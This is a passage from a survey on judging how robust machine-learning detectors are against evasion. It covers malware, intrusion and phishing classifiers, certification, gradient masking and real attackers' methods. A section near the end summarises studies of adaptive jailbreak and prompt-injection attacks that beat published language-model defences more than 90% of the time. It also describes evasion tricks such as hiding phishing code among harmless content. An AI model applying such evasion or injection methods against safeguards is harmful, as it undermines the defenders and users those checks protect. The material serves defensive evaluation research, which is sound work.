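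When two curves cross, neither detector is better at every attack strength, so the tester has to decide how many changes a real attacker could make and compare the detectors at that number. Biggio and colleagues give an example from a poisoning attack on a network intrusion detector. One setting of the detector was slightly more accurate on clean data but fell behind the other once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. They recommend the other setting unless the operator thinks an attacker couldn't realistically supply more than 1%.

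Crossings can also be too small to matter. wAdvNet is ahead of Sec-SVM by 2.1 points (26 apps) at 25 changes and behind by 1.0 point (13 apps) at 50. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which searches partly at random, so another run might change the order.

The false positive rates also have to match. SAdvNet detects more malware than DeepTrust at 25 changes, but it wrongly flags 1.7% of harmless apps, compared with just under 1% for DeepTrust. Raising SAdvNet's threshold to match DeepTrust's false positive rate would lower its whole curve, perhaps enough to remove its lead. Even under the competition's 1% limit on false positives, DeepTrust flagged more than twice as many harmless apps as DREBIN.

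A curve from a search like this may be too high, because the search can miss the worst changes. For DREBIN and Sec-SVM, which are linear, a tester with the weights could have calculated the exact curve by sorting. Sorting would not work for the neural networks, so their curves depend on how good the search was.

Averaging each detector's curve into a single number can hide the point where two curves cross. Suppose one detector catches 90% of malware at every limit from one to five changes and 10% from six to ten, while another catches 50% at every limit. Both average 50%, but the first is much better against an attacker who can make up to three changes and much worse against one who can make up to eight.

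### The gap between obfuscation and full knowledge

Knowledge of the weights may not account for the whole difference in the 2017 results between 90% detection under obfuscation and 60% after two feature changes, because the two tests also differed in other ways. The obfuscation test used about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections, while the attack with full knowledge used the original dataset. DexGuard could also change far more than two features, but it left the manifest almost untouched.

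DexGuard's changes were also not designed to lower DREBIN's score. Renaming classes and methods had little effect because DREBIN checks mainly for calls to Android's own functions, which keep their names. Encrypting the code reduced detection the most because it hid many of those calls, but DREBIN could still use the manifest.

The last three attackers in the 2017 study started with the same malware and could make the same changes, so differences in their results reflect what they knew. Imitation was less effective than the attacks that used a surrogate classifier or the real weights, as expected, because its estimates were cruder.

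The obfuscation result shows that ordinary use of DexGuard would not have defeated DREBIN on those apps, but it doesn't show how DREBIN would fare against an attacker who tailors changes to the detector. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with a PDF malware detector that Šrndić and Laskov built in 2013. The strongest attack its designers could think of succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suggested that the detector's nonlinear scoring protected it. Biggio and colleagues then developed an attack that follows the gradient of a nonlinear score, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

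The 2025 competition included a similar test on real Android apps. The attacker did not know the features but could use the detector's scores to choose which content to add and which names to disguise. With at most 100 features changed, DREBIN's detection rate fell from 77.3% to 3.8%.

The full-knowledge attack also excluded obfuscation tools that encrypt an entire app and decrypt it only when it runs. These tools can defeat any detector that relies on static analysis, but Demontis and colleagues left them out because they may leave traces that would prompt an operator to run the app and watch its behaviour. The figure of 60% after two changes is therefore a bound only for attackers who do not use them.

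### When malware looks like a harmless app

Imitation was the weakest of the three targeted attacks, but with enough changes it exposed a problem that no learning algorithm can fix. A classifier scores an app using only its feature vector, so a malicious app and a harmless app with the same vector get the same score. The classifier must then either miss the malicious app or wrongly flag the harmless one.

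The same is true of whole collections of apps. Let P be the distribution of feature vectors among the altered malware and Q the distribution among harmless apps. For any classifier and any threshold,

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false positive rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

where TV(P, Q), the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of vectors. The vectors that the classifier flags are one such set. If the two distributions are identical, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch only 1% of the malware. If the distance is 0.2, it can catch at most 21%.

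Demontis and colleagues found that after many changes, the imitating attacker's malware closely resembled harmless apps, even though the attacker removed nothing from the manifest. They concluded that the weakness lay in the choice of features. As evidence, they compared the average share of features present in each of DREBIN's eight categories, such as permissions and network addresses. Two groups of apps could match on all eight averages and still contain different combinations of features, so the comparison does not prove that every classifier would fail. It is also uncertain whether an attacker could make so many changes to a working app.

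If the vectors become indistinguishable, the defender needs features that are harder for an attacker to imitate. Demontis and colleagues tried a version of Sec-SVM that used only the manifest, whose features the attacker could not remove. This version detected noticeably less malware even without an attack, and the attacker could still add features to the manifest.

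## Checking that the simulated attack is strong enough

A white-box test measures only the damage that the simulated attack found. If the attack missed some changes that would have worked, the true worst case is greater. The result is therefore not necessarily an upper bound on what a real attacker could do, though people often read it as one.

A certificate limits the worst case from the other side, by proving that no allowed change can alter the classifier's decision on a given input. The true worst-case degradation lies between the two figures:

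$$\Delta_{\text{found}} \le \Delta_{\max} \le \Delta_{\text{certified}}$$

### A bracket around the worst case

Suppose a tester runs several attacks on a classifier, tries to certify each of 1,000 test inputs, and sorts the inputs into four groups:

| Group | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 50 |
| Right, but an attack found a change that works | 400 |
| Right, with no successful attack and no proof | 250 |
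| Right, with a proof that no allowed change works | 300 |

Accuracy is 95% without an attack and 55% under the best attack found, and a proof certifies that no attack within the threat model can reduce it below 30%. The worst-case loss of accuracy is therefore between 40 and 65 percentage points. The 250 undecided inputs, which the attack did not break and the proof did not certify, account for the whole gap. A better attack would break some of them, and a tighter proof would certify others.

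Reporting 40 points as the worst case means assuming that all 250 undecided inputs are safe. An operator who needs at least 50% accuracy under attack cannot tell whether this classifier is good enough. One who needs only 25% can stop testing, because the certificate already guarantees 30%.

The bracket is valid only if all three figures describe the same classifier and the same allowed changes. For example, an attack that may change each feature by up to 0.1 and a certificate that covers changes of up to 0.05 do not form a bracket at either limit.

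### Proving that no change works

For a linear detector with a simple limit on changes, sorting the weights gives the exact worst case, so the figure the simulated attack finds equals the certified one. The exact worst case is harder to find for other models.

Calzavara and colleagues built TreeCert, a tool for decision trees. The tester lists the changes an attacker can make, the cost of each and the attacker's total budget. TreeCert works out the range of values each feature could have after an attack, then follows every branch that a value in those ranges could lead to. For example, if a feature is 6 and the attacker can lower it to 4, a node that tests whether the feature is at most 5 could send the input either way. TreeCert certifies an input if every end point the input could reach gives the correct label. It never misses an attack, but it can raise a false alarm because its ranges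 may include combinations of values that no attacker could produce.

They tested it on trees that predict people's incomes, house prices and wine quality. For small enough budgets, they also calculated the exact error under attack. The table gives the results for the largest budget in each task.

| Task | Error without attack | Exact error under attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 14% | 20% | 21% |
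| House price | 10% | 18% | 19% |
| Wine quality | 24% | 38% | 40% |

For wine, the worst-case degradation is 14 points, and TreeCert's proven upper bound is 16. The exact calculation quickly became impractical. For income, each increase in the budget roughly tripled the running time, and the next increase would have taken more than 12 hours. TreeCert always finished in under an hour. Calzavara and colleagues tested only single trees here and left forests to future work.

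Exact methods also exist for small neural networks, but according to *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026), neither these nor the faster approximate proofs that followed have scaled to models with billions of parameters. Randomized smoothing can handle such models because it needs only their outputs.

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that most copies receive. A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of noisy copies (more than half) receives the winning label, then no change smaller than

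$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32.

The tester has to estimate p from a limited number of copies and use a cautious estimate. If 200 copies out of 200 receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.966, which gives an R of 0.46. If 10,000 out of 10,000 agree, R rises to 0.80, so fifty times as much computation less than doubles the certified distance. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the long running time the method's main weakness. A tester who uses fewer copies has to accept a higher risk of certifying an input wrongly or of failing to certify a robust one.

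Li applied smoothing to intrusion detectors built on language models, which took 220 model runs for each record of network traffic. A network that produces a million records a day would need 220 million runs a day. On two datasets, certified accuracy was between 14% and 57% without extra training on noisy records. With that training, it was between 55% and 100% against an attacker who could change each directly controllable feature by up to 0.05. A third dataset needed still more noisy training data.

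The features an attacker can control include packet header flags, which are either 0 or 1. Switching one flag is a change of 1.0, while Li's median certified distances ranged from about 0.45 to 0.96. Li points out that an attacker limited to the distances used in the tests cannot switch a flag. A real sender can set flags freely, so a certificate with a distance below 1.0 does not cover an attacker who switches even one flag.

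Certificates for malware detectors have similar limits. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for Windows programs that takes a vote over 50 altered copies of each file's features. It blanks out a fifth of the feature groups in each copy and adds noise to some of the rest. The certificate covers changes to the features within a certain distance, and the tester still has to find out whether real malware authors stay within it. Earlier certified detectors listed in the paper cover other kinds of change, such as adding bytes to the end of a file or altering one continuous block. The paper's statistical method, the Wilson score interval, is also an approximation, so the true risk of a wrong certificate may be somewhat higher than stated.

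Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that certification requires. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes for the full certificate that take less computation, but their guarantees hold on average over many inputs instead of for each one. An operator could use an average guarantee to bound a detection rate, but not to guarantee the result for a particular file.

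A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. An operator who certifies that classifier but deploys the original to save time has no guarantee.

### Attacks that fail because the gradient is hidden

Without a certificate, the tester's estimate of robustness depends on how strong the attack is. White-box attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient of the score. A defence can remove or distort the gradient without making the classifier harder to fool.

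Suppose the five-feature detector rounds its output probability to one decimal. The rounded output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no information about features C, D and E. The file with C and D added still evades the detector, even though the detector appears to withstand a white-box attack. An outsider who tried the three possible pairs would find that file within three attempts.

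In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers that had been accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and whose designers claimed they withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some used operations that have no useful gradient, some added randomness that changed the gradient from one run to the next, and others passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful.

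Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each case and kept to the limits on changes that the defences' designers had chosen. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table gives three examples. Accuracies can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the datasets and models differed.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' strongest white-box attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
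|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | 80% | 30% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean up the image | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed the resizing defence considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. In the thermometer encoding paper, images altered to fool a different model lowered the accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% under the paper's white-box attack, which was a sign that the white-box attack was too weak. The model had also been trained on altered images made with that weak attack. It did worse than a model trained the same way without the encoding but with a stronger attack, which had an accuracy of about 50%.

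The two remaining defences also trained on altered images, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their claims. One defence's designers had already run all the checks for hidden gradients.

### Signs of a weak attack

Most of the following checks come from Athalye and colleagues. A tester can run them on any classifier without knowing the true worst case.

| Check | Sign that the attack is too weak |
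|---|---|
| Run black-box attacks as well | A black-box attack does more damage than the white-box one |
| Try random changes within the same limits | Random changes work on inputs where the attack failed |
| Give the attack more steps and new starting points | A one-step attack beats a many-step one, or results are still improving when the test ends |
| Raise the limit on changes | The success rate stays level or falls |
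| Remove the limit altogether | The success rate stays below 100% |

A tester who has a certificate can also compare its results with the attack's. If many inputs have neither a successful attack nor a proof, the attack may be too weak or the certificate too loose. If the attack succeeds on a certified input, either the certificate is wrong or the attack made changes that the certificate doesn't cover.

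Even with the limit removed, some malware may remain detectable if the attacker can only add features. In the five-feature example, a file would always score above zero if feature A had a weight of +3.0. The tester can let the attack remove features too, purely as a diagnostic. The attack should then be able to turn any malicious file's features into those of a harmless file that the detector passes.

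Beating every black-box attack does not prove that a white-box attack is strong, because black-box attacks can be weak as well. The top-score attack built by Suya and colleagues, for example, was weak.

Running several types of attack helps most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose two attacks each evade a detector with 200 of 1,000 malicious files, and 50 files evade it under both. Each attack alone gives a degradation of 20 points, but an attacker who chose the better one for each file would evade with 350 files, a degradation of 35 points. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure. Three attacks that all follow the same gradient are likely to fail together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between a gradient attack, a random search and a transfer attack.

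Researchers have also begun to test the attacks themselves. *AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. It gives each attack the same number of calls to the model and measures how close it comes to the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The comparison revealed programming faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes how the benchmark ranks attacks by their average score across many models, and how its organisers can update the ranking as new attacks appear. For most networks nobody knows the true smallest change, so a top rank shows only that the other attacks did no better. A tester who works with malware could also run the attack on a linear detector first and compare its result with the exact answer, which can be found by sorting.

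### Two intrusion-detection studies

Two studies from 2026 draw conclusions about network intrusion detectors from white-box tests without running most of these checks.

In June, Raj and colleagues wrote that models that withstand white-box attacks "will necessarily resist weaker black-box variants". This is true of a model that withstands every white-box attack, but not necessarily of one that has survived one or two particular attacks, as thermometer encoding showed.

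Raj and colleagues tested their two neural networks with only two attacks, both based on the gradient. One takes a single step, and the other takes 40 steps from a single starting point. They ran no black-box attack on either network, so their experiment cannot confirm the claim. The gap between the two attacks also suggests that the single-step results fall well short of the worst case:

| Limit on the change to each feature | Single-step attack | 40-step attack |
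|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.4% |
| 0.05 | 56.1% | 45.3% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 28.7% |

These accuracies are for the network they recommend for real deployments, and they cite 95.5% when they recommend it. Their own stronger attack had already lowered accuracy by 13.7 points at the same limit, compared with 3.6 for the single-step attack, and other attacks might lower it further.

The random forest was attacked only with records altered to fool one of the neural networks, and its accuracy fell to about 27%. That is enough to show the forest is vulnerable to these records, even without testing a stronger attack. The neural networks' higher accuracies are less certain, because a stronger attack could lower them.

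The forest's accuracy stayed at about 27% when the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.1. This would normally be a warning sign, but the forest may already have been labelling everything harmless. Harmless traffic made up 26.9% of the test records, so labelling everything harmless would give almost exactly this accuracy and leave the attack little to gain.

Raj and colleagues also report a metric called CLEVER, which they describe as a certified robustness metric. The published CLEVER score estimates, without proof, the smallest change that would alter a model's decision. Their version is the average distance between records of the same class. This formula does not involve the classifier, so it would give the same value for a robust model and a fragile one. They acknowledge that their scores are not guarantees and that an attacker who adapts to the classifier's responses could do more damage.

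A month earlier, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) had argued in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* that a well-designed intrusion detector may need no special defence. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 input features. The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. When the largest changes were allowed, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against this network, compared with more than 50% against deeper ReLU networks that had trained on altered traffic.

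elShehaby and Matrawy reason that a design that holds up against a white-box attacker will do even better in practice, where attackers know less. All three of their attacks follow the gradient, however, and they attribute ReLU's advantage to "gradient masking", another name for hidden gradients. If they are right about the cause, the low success rate may show only that the attacks failed to find changes that exist. An attack that does not use gradients could then do much better, including one by an outsider.

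Their explanation may be wrong or incomplete. ReLU blocks the gradient only through units with negative inputs, and gradient attacks routinely defeat ordinary image classifiers that use it. The attacks also lowered the small network's confidence considerably, even when they failed to change the label, so the gradient must have helped somewhat. This partly favors the design, but it also suggests that many inputs ended up closer to the threshold, where a stronger attack might have succeeded.

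The results do support the narrower conclusion that the small network was harder to fool with these three attacks. As expected, success rates rose with the limit on changes, and the many-step attacks generally beat the single-step one. The small network's advantage over the deeper networks may come partly from having fewer features, since an attacker who can slightly change 30 features has less room than one who can change 123. A random search and a transfer attack would also have been useful. The recommended network may also be small enough for an exact proof of how robust it is to changes of a given size. Neither the attack results nor such a proof would show whether anyone could carry out these attacks on a real network.

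### Attacking the whole defence

An attack can follow the gradient perfectly and still be too weak because it ignores part of the defence. Some malware detectors have a second model that checks for signs of tampering. An attack that targets only the main detector may produce files that the second model flags, which makes the combined defence look stronger than it is. An adaptive attack targets both models and counts a file as a success only if it evades both.

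Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested eight Android malware detectors in this way, using 3,104 malicious apps and a white-box attacker who knew both models. The strongest detector, PAD-SMA, trains both of its models on altered examples. In its original evaluation, its accuracy stayed above 83.45% against 15 gradient attacks, even with no limit on the number of changes. Such high accuracy against unlimited changes was itself a reason to suspect that the attacks were too weak.

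The new attack evaded PAD-SMA with 36.3% of the apps when it changed fewer than ten features, 89.8% when it changed up to 50, and 94.6% with no limit. It altered only the feature vectors and did not build working apps, so a real attacker might do less well. Four other detectors with a second model, which had not trained on altered examples, missed every app once the attacker could change 20 features.

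Jafari and Shameli-Sendi think earlier tests failed partly for reasons that had little to do with the defences. Testers had used too few attack steps and the same settings for every detector. Gradient attacks also produce fractional values, which the tester has to round to 0 or 1 for yes-or-no features. A better rounding rule raised one existing attack's success rate on PAD-SMA from 8% to 37%.

Tests of language models have the same problem. Developers try to prevent jailbreaks, in which users obtain harmful content, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in documents or web pages take control of the model. They often test their defences on a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. A defence can do well on such a list just because nobody designed the attacks to beat it.

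Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences found that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences against prompt injection, the success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks and above 95% with adaptive attacks. The researchers gave the attacker a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

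More recent studies have found gaps of very different sizes between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one model. On another model, the gap was 11.5 points. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap for its own defence, which stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The smaller gap could mean that the defence is strong or that the adaptive attacks were weak. In one group of attacks, the attacker received no clear signal of whether an attempt had worked.

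*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in program code, which checked the model's answers before the user saw them, stopped all 15,000 attacks. The found degradation was therefore zero, but without a proof, an untried attack could still succeed.

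Testing with fixed attacks can even rank defences in the wrong order. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) found that, on one model, one of two defences was stronger against fixed attacks and the other was stronger against adaptive attacks. A developer who had seen only the fixed-attack results could have chosen the defence that was weaker against adaptive attacks.

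## When the bound overstates the danger

A white-box test with a strong attack shows how badly a classifier could fail. The deployed classifier may do much better, because real attackers rarely have its weights and often use simpler methods. It is also usually one of several defences, and its operator may retrain it every month. These reasons for discounting the bound vary in strength, and some do not show that it is too high.

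### What an inflated estimate costs

An operator who overestimates attackers may pay for protection that does more harm than good. Robust models, which developers train to withstand altered inputs, usually make more mistakes on ordinary ones. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, weigh this loss against the benefit. Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, a robust model has accuracy A − z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model makes mistakes no more often on attacks than on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models do equally well when

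$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = Ap$$

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only when it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

The assumed 100% attack success rate is common in white-box tests. If only a third of attacks fooled the normal model, the robust model could lose no more than 0.28 points and still break even. An operator who relied on the white-box figure might accept a loss of 0.9 points and end up with more mistakes than before.

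The calculation changes when a missed attack costs much more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent loan whose proceeds disappear abroad. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model could lose about 48 points of accuracy and still be the better choice when every attack succeeds, or about 14 points when a third do. Few robust models lose that much, so the operator would probably make the same choice with either estimate.

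Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They say that training one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Their advice depends on how often attacks happen and how often they succeed, which a worst-case bound does not measure.

### Attackers without access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who could access their projects' models and data. They compared the answers with what researchers assume about six kinds of attack. Companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access at all. Published black-box evasion attacks often assumed more queries than outsiders could realistically make.

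The survey does not show that evasion is impossible in practice. Grosse and colleagues found all six kinds of attack relevant to real systems and note that some attacks need few queries. The survey asked mainly about public access, so true exposure may be larger. Its respondents worked on many kinds of AI projects, whereas a spam filter has to accept messages from strangers. A spammer can open an account behind the filter and see which messages arrive, as Lowd and Meek's simulated attacker did.

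Network intrusion detectors are harder to probe. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) argues that outsiders see neither the detector's scores nor its decisions. An outsider can instead train a surrogate model and rely on its attacks transferring to the real detector, or change the traffic blindly, which gives inconsistent results.

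The size of this gap varies. Longari and colleagues' study of car networks used six detectors, two datasets and three gradient-based attack methods. Its grey-box attacker had the target's training data but not its model. Its black-box attacker had only data from a similar car, which the researchers simulated by splitting each dataset in two. The table gives the average fall in detection rate, in percentage points.

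| Attack method | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay BIM | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| L2 BIM | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

With the strongest method, the white-box attacker did three times as much damage as either the grey-box or the black-box attacker. The similar results for those two do not prove that the training data was worthless, because some black-box surrogates shared the target's architecture and none of the grey-box surrogates did.

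When one of the six models served as the grey-box surrogate, evasion attempts raised the other models' detection rates by an average of 1.6 points. Almost all of the increase came from one type of attack, for which detection rose by up to 17 points even though the average change to the packets rounded to zero. The increase may therefore reflect a problem with the baseline more than a mistake by the attacker.

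The white-box figures may also include evasions that would do an attacker little good. Longari et al. found that some altered packets escaped detection by becoming almost identical to normal traffic, so the car would have behaved as if nobody had attacked it. Packets also have to be prepared in advance, because messages pass too quickly for the attacker to calculate changes on the spot. Prepared sequences were easy to reuse for only two of the twelve message types tested. For the other ten, they worked reliably only when the preceding traffic almost exactly matched the original.

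Missing knowledge mattered much less in one experiment from *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. A fictional winery alters its reported measurements so that a rating agency's small neural network will overvalue a wine. The true measurements give a value of about 1.4, and the winery wants 3. The table shows how far the resulting value was from 3 when the winery could make changes of up to 0.5 in total size.

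| What the attacker knew | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Everything | close to 0 |
| All the training data, but not the network's design | close to 0 |
| The 7 most predictive of the 11 features | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least predictive features | 1.36 |

The distance without an attack was about 1.6, so an attacker who knew only the least predictive features achieved little. An attacker who had all the data did almost as well as the white-box attacker, so hiding the network's design would have gained the agency almost nothing. Two small networks trained on the same 11 measurements probably learn similar rules, whereas the car detectors differed greatly in design. An operator therefore can't assume that a worst-case bound overstates the danger to one system by as much as it did in a study of another.

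Laboratory tests of transfer often give the attacker a surrogate that closely matches the target. After struggling to build surrogates for attacks on large technology companies' services, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the match is poor. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they varied whether the attacker and the target used the same data source, model architecture and balance between the two classes. This gives eight combinations, from a complete match to a complete mismatch, and a real attacker usually doesn't know which one applies.

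"Your Attack Is Too DUMB" tested evasion attacks on three image tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, using pictures from Bing and Google and models of three architectures trained on data with four different class balances. In about 13,000 tests, the attacks were noticeably less successful when the attacker's model and the target differed in these respects. A difference in class balance could be a serious obstacle, which matters for security because malicious inputs are usually rare and defenders often rebalance their training data. The attacks also transferred poorly between architectures.

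A poor surrogate weakens attacks that depend on imitating the target, but the operator still has to test against cruder changes. Alecci and colleagues found that simply obscuring the images, which requires no surrogate, was an effective attack.

Even black-box results from the laboratory can be too pessimistic. Researchers have reported attacks on image classifiers that succeed more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. But Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacked cloud services instead of models on their own computers and found the attacks less effective than published results suggested. They attribute the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks' efficiency. They tested image services, and a malware scanner that runs on a customer's computer may be easier to probe.

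An attacker who lacks access to the model can also gain it suddenly. An employee may leave with a copy, an intruder may steal it, or the operator may publish it, as Google did with a model that Gmail uses. If the weights of an average detector in the car study leaked, the damage from the strongest method would rise from about 10 points to 31.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) followed up with evidence from companies. The team included researchers from Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence.

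They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse. They found no incident in which an attacker used gradients or the kind of carefully calculated changes that researchers study.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them. The researchers examined the phishing pages among these by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, which is probably why the detector had trouble with them. In a small number of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

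Neither search could have found every gradient-based attack. The incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a successful evasion may go unnoticed. If each such attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in the database, there would still be a 61% chance of finding no entry after 500 attacks. Grosse and colleagues note that an earlier survey of practitioners found reports of evasion attacks in the wild, although such reports do not show that the attackers computed gradients.

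The phishing sample has a different weakness. It contained pages that the detector was unsure about, so it left out any that the detector had confidently called harmless. An attacker who used gradients to push the score as low as possible, as Biggio and colleagues' simulated attacker did, would produce that kind of page. The sample would be more likely to include pages from an attacker who stopped just past the threshold.

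It is also hard to tell from a finished page how its author chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues call the search for such evidence a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof practically impossible to provide. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they conclude in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The bound describes the worst input an attacker could submit, however they found it, so proof that attackers never compute gradients would not show that the bound is too high. Xu and colleagues' genetic search, for example, evaded two PDF malware detectors without gradients.

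A gradient mainly saves an attacker time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could run essentially the same search without one, by trying random changes and keeping the best. The gradient shows which positions in a file matter most, so an attacker without it would have to test more candidates. That could still make an attack impractical if each test were a query to a closely watched system.

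The phishing study is stronger evidence about where to spend money. If most missed pages are new, the company may gain more from collecting recent examples than from training against gradient attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy make a similar argument for network intrusion detectors, where they consider the most practical attack to be simple blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model. These changes are still evasion, so they belong in the test.

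### Skill, time and queries

A 2021 contest let outsiders show how they would attack a phishing detector. The security company CUJO AI provided seven models and ten artificial phishing pages. Contestants had to alter the code of each page so that it looked exactly the same in a browser but a model gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Each success earned one point, for a maximum of 70. Ties went to the contestant who had made fewer queries, and a complete entry took 70 queries.

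CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) lists nine participants. These are some of the results:

| Place | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winners and the third-placed contestant relied only on their knowledge of the field. Both entries hid the original page's code among harmless content so that the detector would miss it, then had the browser restore it. The last-placed participant made more than 300 times as many queries as the winners but had almost no success at evading detection.

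CUJO AI's own testers knew something about how the models worked but used about 5,000 queries to earn all 70 points. Skill may have mattered more than this knowledge, although the testers may also have had less reason to limit their queries.

The contest does not show that attackers would choose the same methods elsewhere. Its rules rewarded using few queries, and the winning team knew that a rival had already finished with 343, which CUJO AI says ruled out standard attacks. Kaspersky had put two data scientists on the team, so the winners may have avoided more mathematical methods because of the scoring rather than a lack of expertise. An attacker who did not need to limit queries might choose differently.

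The contest also did not show that a worst-case bound would have been too pessimistic. The attackers' lack of access changed how they worked, but four of the nine participants still got all ten pages past all seven models. A white-box test that predicted a detection rate of zero would have been exactly right for these pages.

The results also show that query count is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The winning team made the fewest queries of anyone with full marks but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed contestant made nearly twice as many queries but submitted first.

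Research papers rarely count the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none measured human work. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge can still be worth having, because such attackers are more common.

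This argument is sound as long as skill stays scarce. The contestants published their methods, so others can now repeat them without having to invent them. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a related point from Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos. He said that for a criminal business, the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than calculating the changes.

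AI models can now write and test much of the software for such a tool, so cost estimates from 2023 may already be too high. Someone had to build McFadden and colleagues' program for disguising Android malware and collect the data for it, but it could then disguise new samples without an expert choosing the changes. An operator who discounts a bound because attacks need rare expertise should therefore review that decision often.

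### Other layers

A test of a classifier on its own leaves out everything else an attacker has to get past. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, which had four layers. The first layers were meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Every layer combined machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning was most useful in the last one, which few events reached.

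The system's response took time and depended on several layers, so a spammer could not easily tell which layer had caught a message. An attacker trying to learn from the deep-learning model's outputs might not know that the model existed. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small share of malicious activity got past the whole system, and only with enormous effort.

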